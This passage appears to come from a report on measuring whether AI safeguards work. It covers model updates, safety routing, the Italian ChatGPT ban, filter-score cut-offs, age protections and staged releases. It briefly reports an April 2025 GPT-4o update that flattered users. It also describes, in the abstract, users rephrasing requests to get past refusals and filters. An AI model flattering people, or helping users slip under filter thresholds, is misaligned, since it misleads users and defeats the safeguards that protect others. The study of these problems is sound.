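Other parts of the product may change on the day a safeguard is released. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils More Advanced Model as Race With Google Heats Up* (2025) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that an update with the same date stopped ChatGPT from automatically sending harder questions from free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan to a more powerful model. Comparing these users with other subscribers would mix the effects of the two changes. A model can also change while its name stays the same.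 OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a new default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 and another style change on 10 February.

People do not all use the same model at the same time. How much an evaluator can learn from this depends on who decided which model each person used.

Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can choose a dated snapshot, which stays fixed, or a name that always points to the newest version. When OpenAI updates the model behind that name, only the apps using it change. Because OpenAI chooses the date, no app changes in response to trouble among its own users that week. Comparing the two groups of apps is therefore fairly credible, provided that their users' risk would have followed the same trend without the update. That condition could fail because careful developers may be more likely to choose a fixed snapshot, and risk among their users may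 be changing differently. The evidence is weaker when a developer chooses when to move an app to a new snapshot, because the developer may be reacting to a scandal.

OpenAI can see the requests that these apps send, but usually only the developer can find out what happened to the app's users. Outsiders can still use pinned versions to compare the models' answers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the same 14 emotional scenarios, five times each. Users had complained that the newer models lacked empathy, but the models differed in how they balanced caution and engagement, not in their empathy scores. The study does not show which model left people better off.

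This kind of test also requires the old version to remain available. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 OpenAI removed the model name that pointed to ChatGPT's current version of GPT-4o. The latest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, so outsiders cannot rerun tests on the later versions that ChatGPT's users had.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* describe a gradual rollout of GPT-6.1 Terra, which began to reach accounts in October 2026 depending on their plan, region and workspace settings. Users choose their plan, employers choose workspace settings, and OpenAI chooses the order of regions. If OpenAI also chooses arbitrarily which accounts within a plan and region get the model first, comparing those accounts with later ones would be close to an experiment. Comparing subscribers with free users would not be, because subscribers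 probably use the product more and for different purposes.

Some subscribers can also refuse an update. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paying users could keep the older GPT-5.3 Instant for three months. That leaves two models in use at once, but the people who choose to keep an old model are likely the ones most attached to it.

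The gap between early and late users can be very short. OpenAI rolled out the April 2025 update to GPT-4o over two days. At the rate in the first table, 40 cases per 100,000 users a month, fewer than three cases per 100,000 users would occur in that time. Two days may be enough to detect a change in what people type, but it is far too short to detect harm that develops over weeks.

**Safety routing.** In September 2025, ChatGPT began to send some messages to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had announced the plan at the start of the month. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying that the system may switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system decides message by message, and the switch is temporary.

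When a classifier reroutes messages that suggest distress to a different model, the people whose messages it reroutes will have worse outcomes than others, even if the new model helps them. The same person talks to both models in one conversation, but comparing each person before and after the first rerouted message does not solve the problem, because distress is likely to be near its peak at that point and some of it would have faded anyway.

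The launch date offers a better comparison. OpenAI could run the same classifier on conversations from August, before routing began, to find messages it would have rerouted. Among people who sent such messages, it could then compare those who had selected GPT-4o, for whom routing meant a very different model, with those already using a reasoning model, for whom it changed little. If outcomes improved more among the GPT-4o users from late September, when routing began, routing would be a plausible reason.

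OpenAI chose the date and users chose their model, so the estimate would still depend on parallel trends between GPT-4o users and other users. The period for a clean comparison is also short, because OpenAI updated GPT-5 itself on 3 October, less than a week after Turley's statement. Turley described the system as a test. If OpenAI gave it to some accounts and withheld it from similar ones, its records allow a much better comparison than outsiders could construct.

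After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got it back overnight and paying users later on Tuesday. A reversal like this is useful evidence because, if some harm rose when the update arrived and fell when it was withdrawn, any other cause would have had to come and go on the same days.

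OpenAI reversed the update because the model was behaving badly, but that matters less here than it would for a restriction on users, because a flattering model does not become less flattering by itself. A fall in flattery after the rollback is therefore unlikely to be regression to the mean, though complaints and media attention could fade by themselves. Everyone had the unpatched model for only two full days, a Saturday and a Sunday, so an evaluator should compare them with other weekends. The rollback also removed every change in the update, including the changes to memory.

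OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users before launch and compared them with users who did not have it. The results looked good because the test measured how much people liked and used the model but not how much it flattered them, and even a sound comparison cannot reveal a harm that is not recorded.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for nearly everyone at once, which left no good comparison group, but soon restored the older model after protests. OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

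The other 99.9% of users are a large but poorly matched comparison group, because those who remained on GPT-4o had chosen it over newer models for months. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that emotional engagement with the chatbot played a part in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 on a Reddit forum in the week after its release. Such engagement makes up only 1.8% of ChatGPT use, according to a 2025 paper by Chatterji and colleagues that the study cites. Harm among people this attached to a model is unlikely to follow the same trend as harm among everyone else. OpenAI also gave two weeks' notice, so some users may have been upset, or have moved to other products, before the retirement date. Three days before that date, OpenAI altered the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant, so conditions changed for the comparison group too.

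An evaluator could still learn how losing GPT-4o affected its last users, which matters in its own right. The measured effect would combine any benefit of safer answers with any distress at losing the model, and it would not apply to the millions who had already left it without complaint.

### Comparisons between countries

A regulator sometimes creates the variation. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until late April. The order is useful to researchers because the authority was not responding to a rise in fraud or self-harm, so there is no reason to expect that either was at a peak in Italy.

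Researchers have mostly used the ban to study programmers. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that, in its first two working days, the ban roughly halved the chance that an Italian developer who belonged to an organisation would release software. Their revised study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers over 36,000 users instead of about 8,000 and uses broader measures of output. It finds no significant overall effect, though less experienced programmers became slightly more productive. The two studies reached very different results about the same ban because the sample and the outcome measures had changed.

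Many Italians also got round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Google's index of searches for VPNs was 52.2 percentage points higher in Italy on the first working day than it would otherwise have been, and 20.6 points higher on average over the week. Rival chatbots also remained available. The estimates therefore describe the effect of banning one product when many people could still use it. Evasion would be a bigger problem in a study of harm than in one of programming, because the people most determined to misuse a chatbot are probably the most willing to use a VPN. As with the age-check laws, location records might then count them in the comparison group.

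A ban also removes the whole product, so studying one cannot isolate the effect of refusal training or any other safeguard. It could help show the most harm a safeguard might prevent. If fraud did not fall during a ban that kept fraudsters off the product, a better filter on the same product would be unlikely to reduce it much, at least while other tools were available.

The number of users in such a study makes its estimates look more precise than they are. Kreitmeir and Raschky's margins of error account for correlation across a single user's days but treat different users as independent. A strike or a national holiday would affect thousands of Italians at once, and for such events the study has only one treated country and three others to compare it with. The researchers partly address this by testing for an effect as if the ban had begun a week or a year earlier, and they find little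 effect on either date.

Grouping the data by country is the obvious remedy, but the usual formula then fails. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, start from the true variance of the estimated effect:

σ₁² / N₁ + σ₀² / N₀

N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of countries with and without the ban, and σ₁² and σ₀² measure how much outcomes vary within each group. With one banned country, the model fits that country perfectly, so the formula wrongly estimates σ₁² as zero. In simulations with 100 comparison units and no real effect, a test that should find a false effect 5% of the time found one much more often.

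| Treated units | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 5 | 15% |

Researchers can instead treat each comparison country as if it had the ban and see whether Italy's result stands out, as in the synthetic-control study of deepfake forums. By chance alone, Italy would have the most extreme result one time in four with three comparison countries, and one time in 25 with 24. Evidence from many places where a rule took effect on different dates is stronger still, so the age-check laws in US states are more informative than a ban in one country.

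The blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia in January 2026 are less useful as evidence than Italy's ban. Both governments acted because of a surge in sexualised pictures that was likely to subside even without a block. Within days, X restricted the tool for everyone, so the countries without a block could no longer serve as a comparison group.

### Comparisons between products

If there are no suitable dates or borders to compare across, an evaluator may compare a product that has a safeguard with one that lacks it. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research organisation, did this during the Grok scandal. CIR's *Grok’d* notes that ChatGPT, which filters unsafe prompts, and Google's image tool Nano Banana, which prohibits sexually explicit content, had been "far less visibly abused at scale". It infers that even basic safeguards can be effective.

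The conclusion may well be right. More than half of the abusive requests to Grok that CIR collected used similar or repeated wording, which a simple filter could have caught. But the comparison adds little support, because it depends on what outsiders could see. Reporters and researchers could count Grok's public pictures, but people who use ChatGPT or Nano Banana normally receive theirs in private.

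Suppose two products each make 1,000 abusive images. If outsiders see 90% of the images from the public product and 1% of those from the private one, they will count 900 and 10. The public product will look 90 times worse, even though the safeguards and the harm done by making the images are the same. Public posting adds to the victim's humiliation, so the total harm may differ, but not because of the filters. Grok's own website, for example, attracted less attention than its account on X, although AI Forensics found more explicit pictures on the website.

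CIR's data cannot correct for this. CIR used keywords to collect about 1,600 requests from X during one hour on 7 January, and it describes the result as a snapshot with selection bias. It had no matching sample from the other products.

The products differed in many other ways. Grok, for example, was part of a social network full of strangers' photographs. People who wanted such pictures also had a reason to choose Grok because it would make them, so some of the abuse missing from ChatGPT may have moved there. The watermarks that CIR mentions can help people identify a fake but do not stop anyone from making one.

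Following each product over time would remove the fixed differences between them, but it is hard to believe that they would have followed parallel trends without the safeguard. Musk's bikini post sharply increased requests to Grok but gave people no reason to use Nano Banana.

A researcher could test part of CIR's inference by sending all three products the same requests and the same photographs of consenting volunteers. If ChatGPT and Nano Banana refused requests that Grok fulfilled, their safeguards would clearly affect what the products make. To learn how many people the safeguards protected, the researcher would also need to know how many such requests each company received and fulfilled per million image edits, including those that nobody outside the company saw.

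## What can cut-offs in filter scores and ages reveal?

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. With a content filter, both can be requests to the same product on the same day, which makes the comparison closer than one between dates, countries or products. A filter that blocks everything scoring 0.80 or more will stop a request that scores 0.81 and let through one that scores 0.79, though the two may differ by only a word. The people who sent them should also be similar. If people whose requests scored just above the cut-off later cause less harm than people whose requests scored just below it, the block is the likely reason.

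### How to measure the jump

Comparing all blocked requests with all unblocked ones would be misleading, because requests with higher scores tend to come from more dangerous users. The analyst instead estimates the level of harm at the cut-off itself, once from each side. If S is the score, c the cut-off and Y the later harm, then

effect at the cut-off = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

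The arrows mean that the score approaches the cut-off c from above or below. The main assumption is that harm would change smoothly with the score around c if the filter treated outputs on both sides the same way.

| Score | 0.76–0.78 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.82–0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the filter block the request? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Users who later commit fraud (invented figures) | 10% | 12% | 6% | 8% |

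In this example, the risk of fraud rises by 1 percentage point for every 0.01 on the score. A line through the two unblocked groups reaches 13% at the cut-off, and a line through the two blocked groups reaches 5%, so the block reduces fraud by 8 points. Comparing the averages of 11% and 7% would give only half that effect. A wider range of scores provides more data but includes people who are less alike, so analysts usually give more weight to scores near the cut-off and check whether the result holds for other ranges.

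The design is sharp when the filter blocks every request above the cut-off and none below it. In practice, a company may exempt trusted customers, or a second filter may stop requests that the first lets through. The cut-off then changes only the chance of a block, and the design is fuzzy. To find the effect of the block itself, the analyst divides the jump in harm by the jump in the chance of a block. Suppose that later harm drops by 0.03 at the cut-off while the chance of a block rises from 0.2 to 0.8:

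effect of a block = −0.03 / (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.05

Out of every 100 requests, crossing the cut-off causes 60 extra blocks and prevents three cases of harm, so blocking prevents harm in 5% of those 60 requests. This result applies only to requests like those 60, which are blocked or allowed depending on their side of the cut-off. It also assumes that crossing the cut-off never saves a request from a block and affects harm only through the block. The estimate is fragile if crossing the cut-off raises the chance of a block only slightly. If that chance rose only from 0.2 to 0.3, the analyst would divide by 0.1, which would multiply any error in the measured harm by ten.

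### Two cut-offs on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the fuzzy design to 412 million Facebook comments that about 1.3 million adults in the United States wrote between June and August 2022. Cheng worked for Meta.

A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Above one cut-off, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above a higher cut-off, it deleted the comment and warned the author. The design was fuzzy because Facebook could remove a low-scoring comment after a user reported it, and other systems could prevent the removal of a high-scoring one.

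For each post, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cut-off, then counted the later comments in the thread and the "violations" among them, meaning comments that Facebook hid or deleted. They did the same for each user's first such comment, following the user for 7 to 28 days. The table gives the effects of deletion. Its "short threads" had at most 20 comments beforehand.

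| Group and outcome | Average just below the cut-off | Effect of deletion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short threads, later violations | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Short threads, later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
| Short threads, violations by other users | – | −0.88 | −1.53 to −0.22 |
| First-time offenders, violations in 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
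| First-time offenders, comments and posts in 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
| First-time offenders, violations in 28 days | – | −0.19 | −0.29 to −0.09 |
| First-time offenders, comments and posts in 28 days | – | −2.0 | −10.1 to +6.1 |
| Repeat offenders, violations in 28 days | – | −0.28 | −0.48 to −0.07 |

In the first week, deletion roughly halved violations by first-time offenders. This was partly because they wrote about a third less, but violations per comment also fell by about a quarter. In short threads, most of the fall in violations came from other users, which suggests that deleting one threat can stop a conversation from getting worse. In longer threads, the effect was not statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one.

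The figures only loosely support Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' conclusion that deletion had a lasting effect on rule-breaking but only a temporary one on commenting. Violations fell by 0.12 in the first week and by 0.19 over four weeks, so most of the reduction seems to have come early, although the longer period covers fewer users. The four-week estimate for commenting is compatible with anything from ten fewer comments to six more.

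Hiding a comment had small, statistically insignificant effects on threads and users. Among first-time offenders, it changed violations in the next week by +0.007, with an interval from −0.011 to +0.026. The data therefore rule out a fall even a tenth as large as the one from deletion. The warning may explain the difference, since an author may never notice that Facebook has hidden a comment. Hiding can still protect people who would have read the comment, and the researchers note that hiding might affect behaviour more at a different cut-off.

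The study cannot separate the effect of deletion from that of the warning, because both begin at the same score. Repeat offenders also could not post for 24 hours. The researchers left those hours out of the follow-up, but fear of another suspension could have influenced later comments. Facebook already hid comments just below the deletion cut-off, so the table shows how much deletion adds to hiding. The effect of deletion compared with doing nothing may be larger.

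The comparison looks sound. Scores did not bunch on one side of either cut-off, and the researchers found no significant jumps in placebo tests on behaviour from before the comment.

### What a chatbot company would have to record

A threat on Facebook can harm whoever reads it, so counting violations comes fairly close to counting harm. Harm from a chatbot's answer usually happens later and somewhere else, so evaluating a chatbot's filter requires more data.

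The company has to keep the scores of requests it lets through, at least those near the cut-off, because a log of only blocked requests provides no comparison group. Each record needs the exact score, the version of the filter, the action taken and a code for the account. The version matters because an update can change the same request's score from 0.79 to 0.83. The records do not need the text of the requests, which makes them less intrusive than stored conversations.

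The company also has to follow accounts after a block, including those that become inactive. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how often refusals cause people to leave. The model itself made these refusals, without a score or cut-off. But chatbot responses are partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. Kireyev used this variation in public logs from 15 models, adjusting for the content and riskiness of each prompt.

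In seven of the 13 estimates precise enough to use, a refusal made people less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Many of the effects would have looked much larger without adjustment. For a model called Koala, the gap was 21 points before adjustment and 3 after, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue however the model responds. The method works poorly for models that refuse very consistently, since there are few answered prompts for comparison.

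Someone who leaves after a block commits no further violations on that product, even if they get what they wanted from another one, so the evaluator needs outcomes from outside the product. For fraud, an independent body could match account codes with banks' records of scams. For self-harm, the evaluator could ask users near the cut-off to answer surveys or link their accounts to hospital records, though the people who agree may not be typical.

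Such a study would need a very large number of cases. Suppose that one in 1,000 users near the cut-off would commit fraud if the filter let their request through, and that a block halves this risk. If the chance of a block rises from 0.2 to 0.8 at the cut-off, the fraud rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 per 1,000 users. Detecting that fall with 80% power by comparing averages takes about 131,000 users on each side. Fitting a sloping line to each side instead roughly quadruples that number. Only the largest companies have that many requests near a single cut-off.

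Counting how often the same filter flags each account later would be much easier, but it is a weak outcome measure. Suppose a user makes ten harmful requests a month and the filter recognises six of them. After a block, the user learns to word requests more carefully, and the filter recognises only three out of ten. Recorded violations have halved, but the user is still making ten harmful requests a month, and seven now get past the filter instead of four.

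The Facebook results for individual users have this weakness, because users may have learned to make threats that the classifier missed. Such learning is less likely to explain the fall among other people in short threads, who had no sign that Facebook had deleted anything. A chatbot company could check for it by having people review a random sample of later conversations from both sides of the cut-off, including conversations the filter scored as safe.

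### People who reword their requests

Among users in Kireyev's main analysis who wrote again after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% used tricks to get round the refusal. If determined users learn to score just below the cut-off, the groups on either side of it will no longer be alike.

Suppose 1,000 requests would naturally fall just below the cut-off and 1,000 just above it. On each side, 100 come from determined users, of whom 20% will commit fraud, and 900 from curious users, of whom 1% will. The block has no effect on anyone, so each side should produce 29 frauds. But 50 of the determined users who would have scored just above the cut-off have learned to word their requests to score just below it.

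| | Just below the cut-off | Just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Determined users | 150 | 50 |
| Curious users | 900 | 900 |
| Frauds | 39 | 19 |
| Fraud rate | 3.7% | 2.0% |

The block now appears to prevent nearly half of all fraud, although it prevents none.

Analysts look for this problem with a density test, which checks whether cases pile up on one side of the cut-off. Here, 1,050 requests fall below it and 950 above. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40. With a quarter as many requests, chance would produce the same proportional gap about one time in four, and the test would probably miss a very serious bias.

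The test also works best when everyone who manipulates a score pushes it the same way, as *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) explains. Most chatbot users want a lower score, but safety testers may try to trigger the filter. A second rule that the analyst doesn't know about can also undermine the test if it takes effect at a nearby score. For example, a company might send requests above 0.78 to a more cautious model and block those above 0.80.

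*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) describes other standard checks, including placebo outcomes and a "donut hole" analysis, which leaves out the cases closest to the cut-off because they are the easiest to manipulate. If scores have clearly been manipulated, the analyst may only be able to estimate a range of possible effects. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) estimates such a range for blood donors, but its method requires reconstructing how the scores would have been distributed without manipulation.

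A better approach is to prevent the problem by using the score of each person's first attempt. Someone whose first request scores 0.81 then stays in the blocked group even if a reworded version passes, and the retry correctly counts as part of what happens after a block. The Facebook study's rule of taking the first case close to the cut-off could fail here. If a user's first request scores 0.92 and a reworded one scores 0.79, only the second is within 0.05 of the cut-off, so the analysis would treat this determined user as someone the filter never blocked. The evaluator should therefore exclude people whose first attempt at a task scored outside that range. This would not exclude people who learned about the filter on an earlier account.

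### What would the blocked requests have led to?

Even a perfect estimate of the filter's effect at a score of 0.80 is weak evidence of its effect on requests that score 0.99. The most serious requests are often the most explicit, so they score far above the cut-off, where the filter blocks nearly everything. Blocking may do more good there because the users are more dangerous, or less good because they are more willing to look elsewhere. The score may also measure the classifier's confidence that a request breaks a rule, as Facebook's did, rather than how much damage could follow, so a crude insult can score 0.99 while a carefully worded question about a weapon scores 0.50.

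Nobody can observe what a blocked request would have led to. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail. A judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether that defendant fails to return, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes helping a company consider using software instead of loan officers to decide on small loans. The records showed whether people repaid only if an officer had accepted them, so there was no repayment data for people whom the software would accept but an officer had rejected. It was therefore much easier to evaluate a stricter system than a more lenient one.

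The same holds for filters. Suppose a company blocks requests that score 0.80 or more and is considering a new cut-off. If it might lower the cut-off to 0.70, it can investigate what followed the requests that scored between 0.70 and 0.80, because users got answers to them. If it might raise the cut-off to 0.90, and 5,000 requests a month score between 0.80 and 0.90, there could be anywhere from none to 5,000 extra cases of harm a month, assuming at most one per request. The company can use regression discontinuity to estimate a figure within that range. If blocking a request at 0.80 prevents 0.05 cases on average, raising the cut-off would cause about 250 extra cases a month, but only if the effect stays the same up to 0.90.

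Some of these gaps are easier to fill when a human makes the decision. Different loan officers may treat similar applicants differently, so some applicants of almost every kind get a loan. But an officer may also notice something in an interview that never reaches the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that such hidden information can leave the analyst with only a range of possible answers. If a company keeps its automatic filter's scores, the analyst has the information behind each decision, but a filter with a strict cut-off blocks every request that scores above it.

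A company could learn more from past changes to its filter. If it once used a cut-off of 0.90, it can observe what followed requests that scored between 0.80 and 0.90 in that period, though users and rival products may have changed since. Using two filters at the same time on similar accounts would be better, because each would let through some requests that the other blocked. The company still could not observe what would follow from allowing requests that both filters block, which probably include the most dangerous ones.

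### Turning 18

Age can also serve as a score. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT's teen protections depend on a user's stated or estimated age. If these protections prevent harm, harm should rise when users turn 18 and lose them. Nobody can change their true date of birth, and people a month before and a month after their 18th birthday are very similar.

However, the chance of protection may hardly change on a user's 18th birthday. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and how use changes over time, along with the owner's stated age. Because habits don't change overnight at 18, users whose age OpenAI has to infer from their behaviour will lose protection at different times, with little or no jump at the birthday. A jump should appear mainly among users whose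 correct date of birth OpenAI knows.

Suppose that OpenAI has the right date for 40% of 17-year-olds and removes their protections on their birthdays, while the chance of protection for the other 60% doesn't jump. If cases of self-harm then rise by 2 per 100,000 users, the estimated effect of protection is

2 / (0 − 0.4) = −5 per 100,000

Errors grow in the same way. If one of those two extra cases came from another change at 18, the true effect would be −2.5, half the estimate.

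The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 a week, that would be 12 million people. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* includes OpenAI's reply that the system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The error rate is probably well above average for users near 18, because a 17-year-old is harder to tell from an adult than a 13-year-old is. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has also put adults in the teen version.

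False dates of birth cause a different problem. An 11-year-old who claimed to be 14 in late 2022 would lose the protections in late 2026, at 15. An analyst using the account's date of birth would unknowingly measure the effect on a 15-year-old.

Many other things change at 18. People gain adult legal rights, and many finish school or leave home at about that age. Other apps may lift restrictions on the same day. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that the link to a parent's account ends along with the content restrictions, so parents stop getting safety alerts and can no longer set quiet hours. A jump in harm at 18 could not show which of these protections had mattered. Some users may also turn one of the content settings back on, so the jump would understate the harm of losing protection completely.

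OpenAI tells users about a week in advance that their protections will end. Some users may save a sensitive question until after their birthday, which would move harm from one side of the cut-off to the other and exaggerate the jump. Leaving out the weeks around the birthday would reduce this problem, but the estimate would then depend on extending the lines on each side across the missing weeks.

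OpenAI is gradually introducing the automatic removal of ChatGPT's protections at 18, which offers a way to separate the effect of losing them from the effects of other changes at that age. Some users lose their protections automatically when they turn 18, while others keep them unless they verify their age, but both groups go through the other changes. If self-harm rises by 3 per 100,000 in the first group and by 1 per 100,000 in the second, the loss of protections probably accounts for the difference of 2 per 100,000, provided that OpenAI did not order the rollout by users' risk. To estimate the effect per person who loses protection, the analyst would divide this difference by how much more the share of protected users fell in the first group than in the second.

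OpenAI could also use its age-prediction score in place of age. If it applies the protections above a fixed score, accounts just above and just below that score should be similar, and neither the law nor a school treats their owners differently based on the score. The design would be fuzzy because, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, predictions change over time and adults can remove the protections by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI would have to group accounts by their first score, since adults are much more likely than teenagers to remove the protections this way.

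Comparing users on either side of these cut-offs would not show how the safeguards affect the children who most need protection. The cut-off at age 18 would show what happens when 18-year-olds lose the safeguards, and the cut-off in the age-prediction score would show the effect on people whose age is hardest to predict, many of them adults. Neither would show how well the safeguards protect a 13-year-old whom the system correctly identifies as a minor, or what happens to a 13-year-old whom it classifies as an adult with high confidence, as it apparently did with the testers who registered as adults and then said they were 13.

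## Can anyone show that a staged release prevented harm?

A filter makes millions of separate decisions, so researchers can find many comparable cases around its cut-off, but a company decides only once when to release a model to the public, and that decision affects everyone. Staged release has three main aims, each with a different measure of success.

| Aim | What would show success |
|---|---|
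| Give defenders time to prepare | Attacks that fail after the general release because of work done during the delay |
| Reveal misuse on a small scale | Kinds of misuse that the company finds in the limited stage and blocks before the public one |
| Keep the capability from people who would abuse it | Less harm from those people during the delay, including harm they do with other tools |

These aims can conflict. A company that admits only vetted organisations keeps out most abusers but learns little about how abusers would behave. Restrictions can also fail early. Stability AI at first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the model itself leaked 12 days later.

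### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

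OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), found "minimal evidence of misuse". The researchers monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They saw people discussing misuse, and a few explicit plans for it, but no direct misuse. They attribute the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to media coverage of the announcement. They acknowledge that they could not easily observe sophisticated criminals or governments.

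We would expect little misuse if the delay worked, but also if GPT-2 was never very dangerous. For most of the nine months, the public had only the smaller versions, which may have been too weak to be worth abusing. By the time OpenAI released the full model, students at Brown University had published a similar one, so OpenAI was no longer keeping the capability from anyone determined to get it.

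The delay gave researchers time to work. OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's writing to help people build detectors, and four research institutions studied misuse, detection and bias. To credit the delay with preventing harm, an evaluator would need to find attempts at misuse that failed because of this research.

### The restricted releases of 2026

The models that companies restricted in 2026 can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme for defenders. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview would go to a group of launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

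OpenAI chose wider access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they verified their identities. In May, OpenAI added a specialised model in limited preview, as described in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

Both companies reported large numbers of flaws. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those of high or critical severity). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic was claiming at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Anthropic had surveyed only some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.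 That estimate may be too high, because partners with more to report may have been more likely to answer. According to TestingCatalog, OpenAI said its code-scanning system had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious flaws, but that count doesn't show how many the developers would have fixed without it.

A flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself, and its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

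| Findings in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Most of those reports (3,225) went to maintainers without an outside firm's review, so some may be false alarms. Users also may not have installed the patches, according to the dashboard.

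Critics cite an even lower figure. VulnCheck, a security company, counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The ledger covers Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects and leaves out what partners fixed in their own products, yet Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presents 217 as the number of fixes that Project Glasswing produced. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update.

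Partners' results are much harder to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic says that publishing the details before users have installed a patch would help attackers.

### What would have happened without the delay?

Suppose defenders with early access find 1,000 flaws and patch 600 of them before the general release. If the company had released the model to everyone on the first day, attackers would have exploited only some of the 1,000. The delay prevents an attack only when defenders patch, in time, a flaw that attackers would have exploited. The table shows four possibilities.

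| Hypothetical case | Flaws attackers would have exploited without the delay | Of these, patched in time | Of these, exploited after the general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders patch dangerous and harmless flaws at the same rate | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Defenders patch the most dangerous flaws first | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Most dangerous flaws are in neglected software | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Hardly any of the flaws are useful to attackers | 2 | 0 | 2 |

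The second and fourth cases have the same public record of 1,000 flaws found, 600 patched and two exploited. Yet the delay stopped attackers from exploiting 18 flaws in one case and none in the other.

Patches can also help attackers, who study them to learn what was wrong and then target people who have not installed them. If attackers exploited three flaws they would otherwise never have found, the net benefit in the first case would fall from 12 to 9.

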